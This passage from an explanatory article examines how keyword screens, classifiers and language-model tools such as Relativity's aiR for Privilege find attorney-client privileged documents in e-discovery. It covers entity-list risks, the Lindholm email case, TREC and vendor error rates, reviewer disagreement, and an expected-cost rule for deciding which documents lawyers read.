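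Suppose Adler's assistant exchanges email with 20 people, ten of them lawyers. After one round her score is 0.7 × 10 ÷ 20, or 0.35. In one real review, this kind of link turned up emails between two non-lawyers who were acting for a company lawyer, which a search for lawyers' names would have missed. But a sales director who writes to the same ten lawyers and to 190 other people scores only 0.035. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and think such people are highly likely to take part in privileged exchanges.

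### Language models and the entity list

Companies keep releasing new products that use language models. *AWS Quick legal launch pitches privilege assessment without accuracy figures* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Amazon Web Services announced legal features for its AI workspace on November 30, 2026. The company says the features support privilege assessment and leave the decision to attorneys. Relativity publishes documentation for its tool, aiR for Privilege, that is detailed enough to follow the process step by step.

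The user selects the documents and can upload lists of known attorneys and law firms, according to Relativity's *aiR for Privilege*. The tool looks for both attorney-client privilege and work product, as US law defines them. As of April 2026, Relativity's *Project pipeline steps* gives this sequence:

1. **Prepare Project** organizes the documents for analysis.
2. **Classify Domains** sorts email domains into groups such as law firms, the client and third parties.
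3. **Match Equivalent Domains** links domains that belong together, such as a company's old and new ones.
4. **Validate Entities** groups all of a person's addresses under one "entity" and predicts whether that person has a legal role.
5. **Confirm Privilege Status** is where people mark each entity's effect on privilege in this case.
6. **Populate Privilege Results** runs the language model on the documents.

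People check the software's predictions in steps 2 to 4 and do step 5 themselves. These steps produce the entity list, which gives each person one of three statuses. A "privilege conferring" person, such as the company's own lawyer, can make a communication privileged. A "privilege neutral" person has no effect. A communication that includes a "privilege breaking" person, such as opposing counsel, is not confidential. A keyword screen that includes law firms' names would flag a letter from the opponent's lawyer, but the entity list allows the software to treat the letter as not confidential.

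Mistakes in the list affect many documents at once. In step 4 the software predicts legal roles from email signatures, the language of the documents and other information. If nobody checks a prediction, the software treats it as true. Relativity's *Validate Entities* warns that if the software wrongly marks a lawyer as having no legal role, it may treat her as neutral, and will then mark her privileged documents "Not Privileged". Mistakes about domains are even riskier because, under the rules in Relativity's *Confirm Privilege Status*, marking a domain as privilege breaking overrides every other marking for everyone who uses that domain.

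According to Relativity's *Roles and security permissions*, the people who check the software's predictions can be paralegals or contract attorneys, and they don't need to know the case or understand privilege. A senior lawyer who knows the case well then confirms each status. Relativity expects this to take about two hours in total, though it may affect more documents than any other legal work in the review.

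In the last step, the software writes a separate prompt for each document. The prompt includes the roles of the people and organizations that sent, received or appear in it. The model then predicts "Privileged" or "Not Privileged" and assigns a category. Relativity's *Privilege results fields* defines the categories as follows:

| Category | Applies to | Meaning | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wholly Privileged | Emails | All of it reflects privileged information or advice | Privileged |
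| Privilege Redaction | Emails | Only part of it is privileged | Privileged |
| Privileged Individual / No Privileged Content | Emails | A lawyer is involved, but nobody seeks or gives advice | Privileged |
| Attorney Involvement | Other documents | Reflects advice from a privilege-conferring person or firm | Privileged |
| Related to Legal Matter | Other documents | Concerns an ongoing legal matter but contains no such advice | Privileged |
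| Legalese / No Privileged Content | Other documents | Legal language, but no such advice | Privileged |
| Borderline | All | Unclear | Privileged |
| Not Privileged | All | No clear reason for privilege | Not Privileged |
| Junk Document | All | No useful text | Not Privileged |

The tool predicts "Privileged" even for documents in the two categories with "No Privileged Content" in their names. Relativity's *Prioritize documents for review* explains that the company designed the tool to favor recall over precision and expects it to flag too many documents. Relativity estimates recall above 99%, provided that people have marked the entity list correctly.

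The lawyer also sees a written rationale for the prediction, passages from the document that support it, and "considerations", which describe what might change the call. The software checks that each quoted passage appears in the document and warns the reviewer if one does not. It also drafts a privilege log entry for each document it predicts to be privileged. A rationale can help a lawyer spot a bad call quickly, but under flag-and-confirm nobody reads the rationales for most of the unflagged documents.

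The tool cannot analyze some documents, such as those with no readable text or too much of it. It marks these "Errored", and Relativity tells users to review them by hand. For emails, however, Relativity's documentation lists "Errored" among the not-privileged categories. A team that releases everything outside the privileged categories could therefore release emails that the tool did not analyze.

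If the list marks Adler as privilege conferring, the tool should classify Novak's question as a request for legal advice and probably put the email in "Wholly Privileged". It assesses the test report separately. According to Relativity's *Propagate results to family members*, the tool bases each call on the document's own content and does not extend it to attachments or related threads.

### Copying in a consultant

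Now suppose Novak also copies Mark Lowe, a metallurgist at an outside consulting firm, on the same email. If Adler hired Lowe to help her understand the crack so that she could advise the company, the attorney-client privilege probably survives, because it covers outsiders a lawyer hires to help her give legal advice. If Lowe was helping the factory improve its castings, the company has probably lost that privilege by including him. The email doesn't show which role Lowe had.

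| Method | Original email | With Lowe copied |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword screen | Flags it if Adler is on the list | No change |
| Classifier using only the body | Depends on the score and cutoff | No change |
| Language model with entity list | Flags it if the list has Adler's role right | Depends on the status someone gave Lowe |

An ordinary keyword screen can only add flags, so adding a recipient never removes a flag. A classifier that includes the headers might give Lowe's address some weight, but only if the address appeared often enough in the training documents. The language model can take Lowe into account, but it gets his status from the list. If a lawyer has marked him as privilege breaking, the tool will probably predict "Not Privileged", and a team using flag-and-confirm will produce the email without reading it.

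The order of messages in a thread also matters. If Adler gives advice early in a thread and a privilege-breaking person takes part in later messages, the tool treats the whole document as not privileged. If that person took part only before the advice, it treats the whole document as privileged.

The entity list therefore carries a risk that a crude keyword screen does not. Suppose Lowe's firm worked for both the factory and the legal department, and someone who knew only about the factory work marked the firm's domain as privilege breaking. Every email in which Adler and the firm discussed the lawsuit could then drop out of the flagged set. Favoring recall does not prevent this, because the software treats the incorrect marking as fact.

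In 2013, Gabriel and colleagues suggested a safer order, in which the software first finds everything that was privileged when it was written, and those documents are then reviewed for waiver. If people do the waiver review, a lawyer decides whether Lowe's presence matters. A team using aiR could probably get a similar result by marking doubtful consultants as neutral, which should keep their emails with Adler in the flagged set. The lawyers would have more to read, but documents would no longer be released because of an uncertain fact about Lowe.

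### The Lindholm email

The best-known failure of a privilege screen involved an email that existed in several versions. In July 2010 Oracle's lawyers told Google that its Android phone software infringed Oracle's patents. Ten days later Google's general counsel and another in-house lawyer, Ben Lee, met with an engineer, Tim Lindholm, to work on a response.

On August 6 Lindholm emailed Andy Rubin, the head of Android, and included Lee. He wrote that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, had asked him to investigate alternatives to Oracle's Java technology. He thought the alternatives "all suck" and that Google needed to negotiate a license. Oracle sued Google six days later.

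Lindholm's computer automatically saved nine drafts in about four minutes as he wrote the email. According to ARN's *how google tripped up by bad search*, he added "Attorney Work Product" only in the last draft and filled in the recipients only in the version he sent. The earlier drafts therefore contained neither the label nor Lee's name. Google's e-discovery software did not flag them as privileged, and Google gave eight of them to Oracle, withholding one other draft and two copies of the final email.

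Oracle quoted a draft at two hearings on July 21, 2011, and Google demanded the drafts back. In *Oracle America, Inc. v. Google Inc.*, Magistrate Judge Ryu (2011) held that neither the drafts nor the final email was privileged. Neither the label nor the inclusion of a lawyer made the email privileged. Lindholm had addressed his text to Rubin, and it concerned the negotiation of a license, a task he said came from Page and Brin. When Google's own lead lawyer read a draft in court that lacked the label and the recipients, he described it as an answer to the chief executive's questions about negotiations.

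Google asked the Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, to step in, but Judge Moore (2012) refused in *In Re Google Inc*. She accepted that Lee might well have been acting as a lawyer at the time, but found that Google had not shown that this email was meant to help his investigation.

In the courts' view, the email was not privileged, so the screen was wrong about the versions it caught and only accidentally right about the drafts it missed. It relied on a label and a lawyer's name, which Ryu found insufficient to establish privilege. Google still had to argue about privilege after its opponent had read the text. Legal experts told ARN that the email might never have come to light if the software had caught the drafts.

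A current tool could still treat the versions differently. The early drafts have no recipients in the header, so a language model would find no lawyer in them, and their text reads like business advice. The final version includes Lee, so the tool might label it "Privileged Individual / No Privileged Content", which counts as flagged. A simple precaution is to group near-identical documents and have a lawyer read the whole group if the software flags any of them. This would have worked in 2011, and it fits the law that Ryu applied, under which the drafts of a privileged email are also privileged.

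### Reading problems and missing facts

Language models have eased the problems of matching words without understanding them. A capable model can tell a footer from a request for advice, and it can recognize Novak's question as a legal one even though he uses no legal vocabulary. It can often tell from a message whether an in-house lawyer is discussing a contract's price or the risk of a lawsuit. An email that mixes several business reasons with one legal reason may still be hard to classify, but lawyers disagree about those emails too.

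In a Relativity white paper, Nathan Reff, a manager of applied science at the company, says that generative AI had limited ability to make privilege calls in early tests, and that results were much better when the company combined it with other machine learning. Those tests probably used weaker models than today's. By September 2026, the models behind Relativity's AI tools included GPT-5.2. A stronger model may need less help with the language, but it would still need information about who Lowe was working for.

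Some of the missing facts are in the client's records. An engagement letter would show who hired Lowe, and personnel files would show when Adler joined the legal department. A joint-defense agreement, under which two parties with a common opponent share privileged material, could explain why another company's lawyer was on an email. Someone has to find these records and add the relevant facts to the entity list. Relativity advises users to involve the client when confirming each person's status, so that they do not miss outside context.

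Other facts are in a different document. If Novak forwards Adler's reply to a friend at a competitor, the original in Adler's mailbox does not change. A tool that judges each document by its own text cannot connect the two, but one that searches the whole collection before deciding might find the forwarded copy. A tired contract reviewer could easily miss the connection too.

Some facts were also never written down. Adler may have asked for the test results by phone, or told Lowe in a corridor that she wanted his help with the lawsuit. Neither a better model nor a more careful reader could find that in the email, so someone has to ask Adler.

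## How often machines and lawyers get privilege wrong

Researchers measure how often a privilege screen goes wrong by comparing its flags with lawyers' earlier decisions on the same documents. The recall and precision they report therefore measure how closely the software agrees with those particular lawyers. Companies are reluctant to share their privileged documents, so there are few studies, and many come from firms that sell review services.

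### The TREC 2010 privilege task

The first public test used email that a US energy regulator had gathered while investigating Enron's collapse. In 2010 the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of tests of search technology, invited teams to find every privileged message in it. The collection held 455,449 distinct messages and about 230,000 attachments, according to *Overview of the TREC 2010 Legal Track* by Cormack, Grossman and colleagues. Michael Roman Geske, a lawyer, played the senior attorney who makes the final decision on privilege, and each team could consult him for up to ten hours.

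Two teams took part, and both combined software with human reading. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb and its partner Backstop submitted four lists of privileged messages, and the review company Integreon submitted one. Two of the Cleary-Backstop lists took account of "family links", the connections between an email and its attachments.

| List | Messages flagged | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
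| Cleary-Backstop, broad, no family links | 54,927 | 71.5% | 26.4% |
| Cleary-Backstop, broad, with family links | 42,560 | 63.3% | 30.2% |
| Cleary-Backstop, narrow, no family links | 13,737 | 27.1% | 40.2% |
| Cleary-Backstop, narrow, with family links | 12,554 | 20.1% | 32.7% |
| Integreon | 2,961 | 7.2% | 49.4% |

To make the answer key, the organizers sampled 6,766 messages, and a commercial review firm coded them under Geske's guidelines. Geske then ruled on 536 of them, including every message on which a team appealed the firm's decision. From this sample, the organizers estimated that 20,176 messages in the collection, or 4.4%, were privileged.

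The broad lists were meant to include anything "potentially privileged", and the narrow ones only what was actually privileged. The same team's recall was 27% with the narrow list and 71.5% with the broad one. Cormack and colleagues suggest that searching for potentially privileged messages may be the better way to find the truly privileged ones, which is also the idea behind flag-and-confirm.

Even the best list missed about 5,750 privileged messages. Its elusion, the share of unflagged messages that were privileged, was about 1.4%. Integreon's list missed about 18,700, for an elusion of 4.1%, so a message it left unflagged was almost as likely to be privileged as one picked at random from the whole collection.

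Integreon had spent more time with Geske than Cleary-Backstop had (325 minutes against 125), but it read only 25 documents in preparation, while Cleary-Backstop read 1,500. Across all 22 lists that teams submitted that year, most of them on relevance, teams that read more documents scored higher (a correlation of 0.72), but time with the senior lawyer made no measurable difference. Two teams are too few to explain the gap on privilege. The scores predate modern language models by a decade, so they are a poor guide to what software can do now. The answer key is still useful because it contains some of the best evidence on how reliably lawyers make privilege calls.

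### Keywords against a classifier on 8.7 million documents

The largest study, by Gronvall et al., used a real legal matter with 8,715,165 documents. Attorneys had reviewed all of them and coded 536,788 (about 6.2%) as privileged, and the study used that coding as the answer key. The list of more than 5,500 keywords described earlier flagged 2,493,846 documents, with 94.74% recall and 20.39% precision. Lawyers using the list would have read about five documents for each privileged one they found.

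The recall looks high, but the collection was so large that many privileged documents still got through:

- privileged documents missed: 536,788 × (1 − 0.9474) ≈ 28,200
- documents left unflagged: 8,715,165 − 2,493,846 = 6,221,319
- elusion: 28,200 ÷ 6,221,319 ≈ 0.45%

A lawyer who read 1,000 random documents from the unflagged set would expect to find four or five privileged ones. Even at that low rate, the opponent would have received about 28,000 privileged documents under flag-and-confirm. Lawyers read every document in this matter, so this is the number the keyword list would have missed if they had relied on it.

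Nearly a third of the terms on the list (1,717) had precision below 1%, and together they matched only about 1% of the privileged documents. The word "legal" alone appeared in 61% of the privileged documents (325,500), and more than a third of the documents containing it were privileged.

The classifier, a logistic regression model, did worse than the keywords when the researchers set it to find about the same share of privileged documents. At 94.83% recall its precision was 10.05%, so lawyers would have had to read about five million documents, twice as many as the keywords flagged. But it found 11,090 privileged documents that contained no keyword, 39% of those the keywords missed. Finding them would have meant reading 89,687 more documents, about eight for each privileged one.

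Together, the two methods would have reached a recall of about 96.8% and still left about 17,000 privileged documents unflagged. The classifier might have done better with different training. Nearly nine-tenths of its training documents came from keyword hits and their attached or parent documents, which seems ill-suited to teaching software to recognize privilege without keywords.

### The same method in three legal matters

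Several of the same researchers later tested the keyword-by-keyword neural network classifier described earlier. *CNN Application in Detection of Privileged Documents in Legal Document Review* gives results for three matters, again with attorneys' coding as the answer key. Matter C has the same document totals as the 2019 study and appears to be the same collection, so the two studies are not independent. The ranges below cover four common keywords, and recall for each keyword counts only the documents that contain it.

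| Matter | Documents | Richness | Precision of the keyword alone | Precision of the network at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 360,531 | 13.0% | 29–38% | 79–90% |
| B | 397,289 | 3.6% | 4–10% | 13–24% |
| C | 8,715,165 | 6.2% | 26–51% | 76–91% |

The networks removed most of the false flags in matters A and C, but most of their flags in matter B were still wrong, even though the researchers had trained a separate network for each keyword in each matter. The networks also did little better than logistic regression almost everywhere.

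Part of the gap comes from richness, the share of documents that are privileged. When that share is low, the same rate of false flags produces more of them for every correct one. But matter B was also harder in itself. For the keyword "attorney\*", the reported figures imply that the network wrongly flagged about 10% of the non-privileged documents in matter A and about 28% in matter B. At a 10% rate, its precision in matter B would have been about 45% instead of 22%. A lawyer who had seen only the results for matter A would have badly misjudged how the method would do on matter B, even after adjusting for richness.

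### Tests of language models

The older classifiers mostly counted words, so their error rates may have little bearing on a language model that can understand what the sender of an email is asking for. There is less published evidence on language models and privilege than their wide use would suggest.

The most direct study is *Exploiting the Randomness of Large Language Models (LLM) in Text Classification Tasks* (Huffman, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it can give different answers about the same document on different runs. Users can adjust this randomness. According to the abstract, language models identify attorney-client privileged documents effectively, the randomness settings barely affect performance, and a method that uses the randomness improved accuracy significantly. The abstract gives no recall or precision, so a lawyer can't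 use it to estimate how many privileged documents to expect in the unflagged set.

A review team could use the variation by running each document through the model several times and sending a lawyer any document that it flagged even once. That would catch some errors that come from chance, but it would not help when the model lacks a fact and gives the same wrong answer every time.

*To Redact, or not to Redact?* (2026) tested a small language model on a different privilege, the deliberative process privilege, which lets a government withhold records of its internal discussions before a decision. The model ran on local hardware, so agencies that will not send sensitive files to an outside company could use it. It had better recall than earlier classifiers, which had performed unevenly when researchers trained them on one reviewer's decisions or one office's records and tested them on another's.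 The result is encouraging for language models, but it does not show how often they would err on lawyers' emails.

Most tests of newer models have not measured accuracy on privilege. ComplexDiscovery's *On a 100-document responsiveness test, model price did not predict accuracy* (2026) reports on a June 2026 paper by the e-discovery vendor DecoverAI, which ran nine models on 100 documents. The models judged only whether documents were responsive, although the paper's title refers to privilege. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest recall, finding 26 of the 27 responsive documents, but it flagged 58 documents in total. Because the test had only 27 responsive documents, the model's true recall could be as low as about 81%, compared with the measured 96%.

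Percipient, a document review company, came closer to measuring how often models get privilege wrong. According to ComplexDiscovery, it gave ten versions of current models a 78-document task that included marking privileged documents and drafting a privilege log. Nine of the ten scored within eight points of one another. But Percipient published only a combined score, so readers can't tell whether a model lost points for missing privileged documents or for writing a poor log. Sherman reports in *Frontier AI Models Struggle With Complex Legal Tasks, Benchmarking Study Finds* that many models did well in Percipient's testing on simple work such as document review, while most struggled with more specialized tasks. Privilege review could belong in either group, because most calls are easy but some depend on who hired a consultant and why.

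Stronger models released since these tests probably make fewer language errors, but it is still unclear how many privileged documents they miss in a real collection.

### Vendors' own figures

Companies that sell privilege tools publish much better numbers. Relativity describes a large telecom company that ran aiR for Privilege on 93,000 documents, which contract attorneys had already spent two months reviewing. One attorney using the tool finished in a week. Relativity reports that the new review had 99% recall and 91% precision and found more than 5,000 privileged documents that the contract attorneys had missed, some of which discussed case strategy.

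These figures come from a vendor describing a satisfied customer, and Relativity does not explain who decided which documents were actually privileged. If a lawyer rechecked only the documents on which the tool and the contract attorneys disagreed, for example, any privileged document that both had missed would not be counted, and the tool's recall would look higher than it was.

The 5,000 missed documents are hard to interpret without knowing how many privileged documents the collection contained. The contract attorneys missed half of them if there were 10,000, but only an eighth if there were 40,000. Either would be a serious failure, but missing half would suggest that the original review hardly worked.

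The precision is surprising for a tool designed to favor recall, and Arnold & Porter found that it flagged documents broadly. All the accounts could be accurate, since precision can vary greatly between collections. But a buyer who expects nine out of ten flags to be right may need far more reviewers than she budgeted for.

JD Supra's *AI in eDiscovery* gives another vendor's example, from a government investigation of a healthcare company. Privilege search terms flagged 250,000 documents, and a model rated 145,000 of them as unlikely to be privileged. Attorneys read a sample of those, agreed with the ratings, and removed all 145,000 from privilege review.

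The size of that sample matters. If, for example, the attorneys read 300 documents and found nothing privileged, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 1,450 privileged documents. The attorneys may well have made a sensible decision, but their agreement with the model on a sample does not by itself give an error rate for the rest.

### How often reviewers disagree about privilege

Human reviewers also make errors, and the TREC exercise measured some of them. The organizers had the review firm assess 703 of the sampled messages twice, without grouping the copies together. The firm gave the same answer both times for 612 of them, or 87%, but most of those were plainly not privileged. Of the 146 messages the firm marked privileged at least once, it marked only 55 privileged both times.

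Researchers call this share the overlap. It is the number of documents that both reviews mark as privileged, divided by the number that at least one of them marks. Here it was 55 ÷ 146, or 0.377. If the conflicts had split evenly, scoring one of the firm's reviews against the other would have given about 55% for both recall and precision. The same person may have reviewed some of the messages both times.

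*Predictive Coding Techniques with Manual Review to Identify Privileged Documents in E-Discovery* (Vinjumur, 2018) examines Geske's review of privilege calls made by the firm's lawyers. In a random sample of 223 messages they had coded, he reversed 31 of their 161 "not privileged" calls (19%) and 20 of their 62 "privileged" calls (32%). Geske considered 73 of the messages privileged, and the lawyers had caught 42 of those (58%).

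That figure probably makes the lawyers look worse than they would on an ordinary collection. Most of the 223 messages had been flagged by at least one team, so the sample had a higher share of doubtful cases. Cormack and colleagues report that Geske checked 40 messages that no team had flagged and the firm had coded as not privileged, and reversed the firm's coding on two.

Even two reversals could matter, because the teams left 398,233 messages unflagged. If the firm had wrongly cleared 5% of them, there would be about 20,000 more privileged messages, roughly doubling the official estimate, and every list's recall would be much lower than the table shows. Two reversals are far too few to establish that rate. The number of wrongly cleared messages could plausibly be anywhere from about 2,400 to 67,000, and correcting the firm's false "privileged" calls would lower the total. But the organizers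 corrected only the messages that Geske had checked, so their recall figures still depend heavily on calls by lawyers whom he often overruled.

Vinjumur, Oard and Paik (2014) similarly found, in *Assessing the reliability and reusability of an E-discovery privilege test collection*, that wrong answers in the key were a larger problem than the limited sample size. A larger sample coded by the same lawyers would have narrowed the statistical margins without correcting the lawyers' mistakes.

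Junior lawyers' errors seem to do less damage when their decisions are used for training. Vinjumur's *Evaluating Expertise and Sample Bias Effects for Privilege Classification in E-Discovery* (2015) compared classifiers trained on equal numbers of messages, testing them on 252 messages that Geske had judged. The classifiers that did best were trained on messages chosen without regard to difficulty and coded by the junior lawyers. Those trained on messages from the disputed group did worse, even with Geske's answers. The margins of error were wide, but the result is plausible because scattered mistakes partly cancel out in training, whereas a set made up mostly of hard cases doesn't represent ordinary messages well.

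### The Redgrave study and the first-level reviewers

The most recent comparison of software with reviewers concerns relevance, not privilege. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP published a test of two Relativity products on 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry. The products were aiR for Review, which uses a language model to follow written instructions, and Relativity Assisted Learning, an older classifier. Results were measured against the decisions of a subject expert, who read a random sample of 1,000 documents and found 73 responsive. Redgrave reported 87.7% recall for aiR and 64.4% for the older process.

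Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalyzed the data and objected that the two figures measured different things. In the older process, a document counted only if the first-level reviewers, a team of junior contract lawyers, had also coded it as responsive, but Redgrave applied no such filter to aiR. When Cormack and Grossman compared the tools on equal terms, aiR's apparent advantage disappeared.

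| Tool | Recall of the software alone | Recall when first-level reviewers must agree |
|---|---|---|
| aiR for Review | 88% | 59.5% |
| Relativity Assisted Learning | 97.2% | 64% |

With either tool, requiring the reviewers' agreement removed about a third of the documents that the expert considered responsive. The first-level reviewers had rejected 34% of the expert's responsive documents, and the expert rejected 61% of the documents the reviewers considered responsive. The overlap between the two sets of responsive documents was 0.322.

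This may be relevant to confirmation in privilege review, because a lawyer can wrongly clear a flagged document. If lawyers cleared privileged documents as often as these reviewers rejected responsive ones, confirmation would cause more leaks than a good screen would. There is no evidence that they do. Lawyers may take more care over privilege because they know the harm a leak can do, and people who see only flagged documents may be more inclined to mark them as privileged.

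Cormack and Grossman also calculated how closely each tool agreed with the expert, and collected results from earlier studies. The table adds the TREC privilege result for comparison.

| Who or what is compared | Subject | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| TREC review firm, first and second pass | Privilege | 0.377 |
| Redgrave expert and first-level reviewers | Relevance | 0.322 |
| Redgrave expert and aiR, strict setting | Relevance | 0.421 |
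| Redgrave expert and aiR, liberal setting | Relevance | 0.275 |
| Redgrave expert and S-CAL | Relevance | 0.361 |
| Original review and two later teams, Justice Department request | Relevance | 0.163 and 0.158 |
| One state archivist, judging the same records twice | Three kinds of record status | 0.602 to 0.806 |

The strict setting counts only the documents that aiR rated responsive or highly responsive. The liberal setting, which also counts marginal documents and errors, produced the 88% recall. S-CAL is an older type of classifier that Cormack and Grossman developed, so they have some stake in its success. They trained it on 2,000 of the first-level reviewers' decisions, and it agreed with the expert slightly more than those reviewers did.

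On the strict setting, aiR's decisions also matched the expert's more closely than the reviewers' did, but the expert found only 73 responsive documents, so chance could explain much of the difference. The study covers one matter, one review team and one set of aiR instructions, which Redgrave has kept confidential. The opioid litigation also received so much press coverage that the model's training data may have included more about it than about an ordinary lawsuit.

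### What an error rate means when lawyers disagree

Some disagreements are mistakes. For example, a reviewer overlooks a lawyer's name in a long thread and would change her answer if someone pointed it out. Others are differences of judgment, such as over whether an email to in-house counsel mainly sought legal advice. An error rate counts both the same way, although better software or more careful reading can fix only the first kind.

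Even the senior lawyer's answers, which serve as the answer key, can change on appeal. In earlier years of the TREC exercise, on other topics, teams that appealed a decision could explain their reasons, and the senior lawyers regularly reversed more than 70% of the appealed decisions. In 2010 teams submitted only a list of documents, and the senior lawyers reversed 38% of the appealed decisions across all four topics. Cormack and colleagues ask whether the senior lawyers sometimes missed an important detail because nobody had pointed it out. The topics and teams also changed from year to year, so this is only one possible explanation. In a real privilege dispute someone does argue the point, so the final answer may differ from the one a lawyer gives after reading only the document.

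A court may also disagree with all the lawyers on one side. Google's lawyers argued that the Lindholm email was privileged, and two courts held that it was not. If Google's legal team had written the answer key, the software's failure to flag the drafts would have counted as an error.

Small errors in the key can change recall considerably when privileged documents are rare. In the 2019 study, the lawyers coded about 6.19 million of the unflagged documents as not privileged. If they were wrong about one in 200 of these, the keywords would have missed another 31,000 privileged documents. Although the software would have flagged the same documents, the keyword list's recall would then be about 90% instead of the published 94.74%, and its elusion would be about 0.95%, more than twice the original estimate.

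Disagreement among lawyers also makes very high scores harder to believe. Relativity's 99% recall and 91% precision imply an overlap of about 0.90 between the tool and whoever decided the correct answers. That is higher than the archivist's agreement with their own earlier decisions, and more than twice the overlap between the TREC review firm's two passes. The telecom company's documents may have been unusually clear, or whoever decided the correct answers may have seen the tool's answers first, which can make a reviewer more likely to agree with them. A reader can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how the company made its answer key.

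Error rates are still useful for comparing tools. If two tools run on the same documents and one misses three times as many of those that Geske considered privileged, it is probably the worse tool, even if another lawyer would have judged some documents differently. But the same judgments can be too unreliable to support a claim that a tool finds 95% of all privileged documents. It would help if studies reported separately on documents that several lawyers independently agreed were privileged, because missing one of those is hard to excuse as a difference of opinion.

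### Whether lawyers are more accurate than current models

The evidence does not show whether lawyers or current models are more accurate at privilege review. None of the studies described here tested a current model and a team of lawyers on the same documents and published recall for both against an independent privilege key.

The strongest argument for relying on lawyers is that a senior attorney knows the client and can ask about facts missing from the documents. Studies of this kind can't measure her accuracy, because they usually treat her answers as the correct ones. But in a large review, contract attorneys and junior associates usually read most of the documents, often without knowing the client, so the software's error rates should be compared with theirs.

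The limited evidence on contract attorneys is unfavorable. On the difficult TREC sample, they found 58% of the messages that the senior lawyer considered privileged. Relativity reports that contract attorneys missed more than 5,000 privileged documents in a collection of 93,000. In the Redgrave data, a language model on its strict setting agreed with the expert more than contract attorneys did. Each result has a serious weakness as evidence about current privilege tools: the first involved no language model, the second comes from the seller, and the third concerns relevance rather than privilege. Even so, the results make it hard to defend a rule that a contract attorney's reading is always safer than a good model's.

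A fair test would not be very difficult to run. Researchers would need a collection whose owner agreed to the study, and a random sample of all its documents, including those the software did not flag. Two or three senior lawyers who knew the matter would code the sample independently, then discuss the documents on which they differed. Contract attorneys and the software would code the same documents using the same list of lawyers and consultants. If 4.4% of the documents were privileged, as in the Enron collection, researchers would need a sample of roughly 3,100 to measure a recall of about 90% to within five points. Reading that many documents would take each senior lawyer a few weeks, a modest expense for a company that spends millions on document review.

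## Deciding which documents a lawyer must read

To decide which documents a lawyer should read, a review team needs both the error rate and an estimate of the harm that disclosing a privileged document would do. If one unflagged document in 200 is privileged, a lawyer would have to read about 200 of them, on average, to find one. The team can put a price on the harm that document would do and compare it with the cost of the reading.

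### The expected-cost rule

In 2017 Oard, Vinjumur and Sebastiani, in *When is it Rational to Review for Privilege?*, turned this comparison into a simple model. The software can wrongly release a privileged document or wrongly withhold an ordinary one. The expected cost of a call is the chance of each mistake multiplied by what that mistake would cost:

expected cost = (chance of wrongful release × its cost) + (chance of wrongful withholding × its cost)

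A lawyer should read the document if this amount is higher than the cost of reading it. When the software has chosen to release a document, only the first mistake is possible, so the test becomes:

chance that the document is privileged × cost of a wrongful release > cost of reading

The team sorts all the documents from highest to lowest expected cost, and lawyers read down the list until the next document would cost more to read than to leave unread. In slides for the paper, Oard and colleagues give an example with six documents, whose expected costs are $50, $32, $11, $6, $4 and $1. Reading costs $5 a document, so lawyers read the first four, which costs $20 and leaves $5 of expected loss. Reading all six would cost $30, and reading none would leave an expected loss of $104. The software had classified the $32 document as not privileged and the $1 document as privileged, so under flag-and-confirm,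 lawyers would have read the $1 document and released the $32 one unread.

The cost of reading is the easiest to find, and Oard and colleagues take their $5 figure from a 2012 federal case. They assume that each wrongful release has a 2% chance of pushing the client into a $100,000 settlement, for an expected cost of $2,000. They also assume that a party with 500 privileged documents can wrongly withhold about 20 others before a challenge threatens all its privilege claims. The party then settles for the same $100,000, which works out to $5,000 per mistake.

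It is odd that a wrongful withholding costs more than a leak, since the party can still produce the withheld document. This happens because the method spreads one large loss over a few mistakes. With the 536,788 privileged documents in Gronvall's study, it would give a price of less than $5. These prices are only illustrations, and a team has to work out its own.

The paper's opening example also needs correcting. It compares a manual review of 50,000 responsive documents, which finds 99% of the privileged ones, with software that finds 80%. The paper's totals of 500 privileged documents missed by the manual review and 10,000 by the software are correct only if all 50,000 documents are privileged. If 5% were privileged, the manual review would miss 25 and the software 500. The manual review costs $250,000, so it would then be worthwhile only if each leak cost more than about $526, compared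 with about $26 in the original example.

### Counting the lawyer's mistakes

The basic rule assumes that a lawyer who reads a document always gets it right. Later in the paper, Oard and colleagues drop that assumption and compare two totals:

- software's call: expected cost of the software's mistakes + cost of running it
- lawyer's call: expected cost of the lawyer's mistakes + cost of reading

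A lawyer should read the document only if the first total is higher.

The more privileged documents a lawyer misses, the higher a document's chance of being privileged must be to justify reading it. If a perfect reader should read every document with at least a 0.25% chance, a lawyer who catches only 58% of privileged documents, as the contract lawyers did on the difficult TREC sample, should read those with at least about a 0.43% chance (0.25 ÷ 0.58). Software can lower this threshold by helping lawyers catch more. In a user study, Vinjumur found that lawyers caught significantly more privileged documents when the screen showed automatic notes, such as the roles of the people in an email, and their reading time did not measurably change.

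A team can estimate the lawyer's side of the comparison only if it records what happens when she reads. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proposes separately recording the machine errors that reviewers correct, the errors they accept, the correct results they change, and the cases they pass on to someone else. Most of these categories would also work for privilege review.

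### A worked example with 6.2 million documents

If reading a document costs $5 and wrongly releasing a privileged one costs $2,000, a lawyer should read any document with more than a 0.25% chance (5 ÷ 2,000) of being privileged.

The keyword list in Gronvall's study left about 6.2 million documents unflagged, of which roughly 0.45% were privileged. That rate is above the threshold, so on average these documents are worth reading. Reading them all would cost about $31 million, while releasing them unread would cause an expected loss of about $56 million.

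If a Rule 502(d) order against waiver cuts the average loss to $200, the threshold rises to 2.5% and the expected loss falls to $5.6 million. That is much less than the cost of reading, so the set as a whole can be produced unread.

But the average includes a small group of documents that lawyers should read at either price. The table separates these 89,687 documents, which the study's classifier picked out, from the rest.

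| Part of the unflagged set | Documents | Share privileged | Cost of reading | Expected loss at $2,000 | Expected loss at $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked out by the classifier | 89,687 | 12.4% | $0.4 million | $22.2 million | $2.2 million |
| The rest | 6,131,632 | 0.28% | $30.7 million | $34.2 million | $3.4 million |
| Whole set | 6,221,319 | 0.45% | $31.1 million | $56.4 million | $5.6 million |

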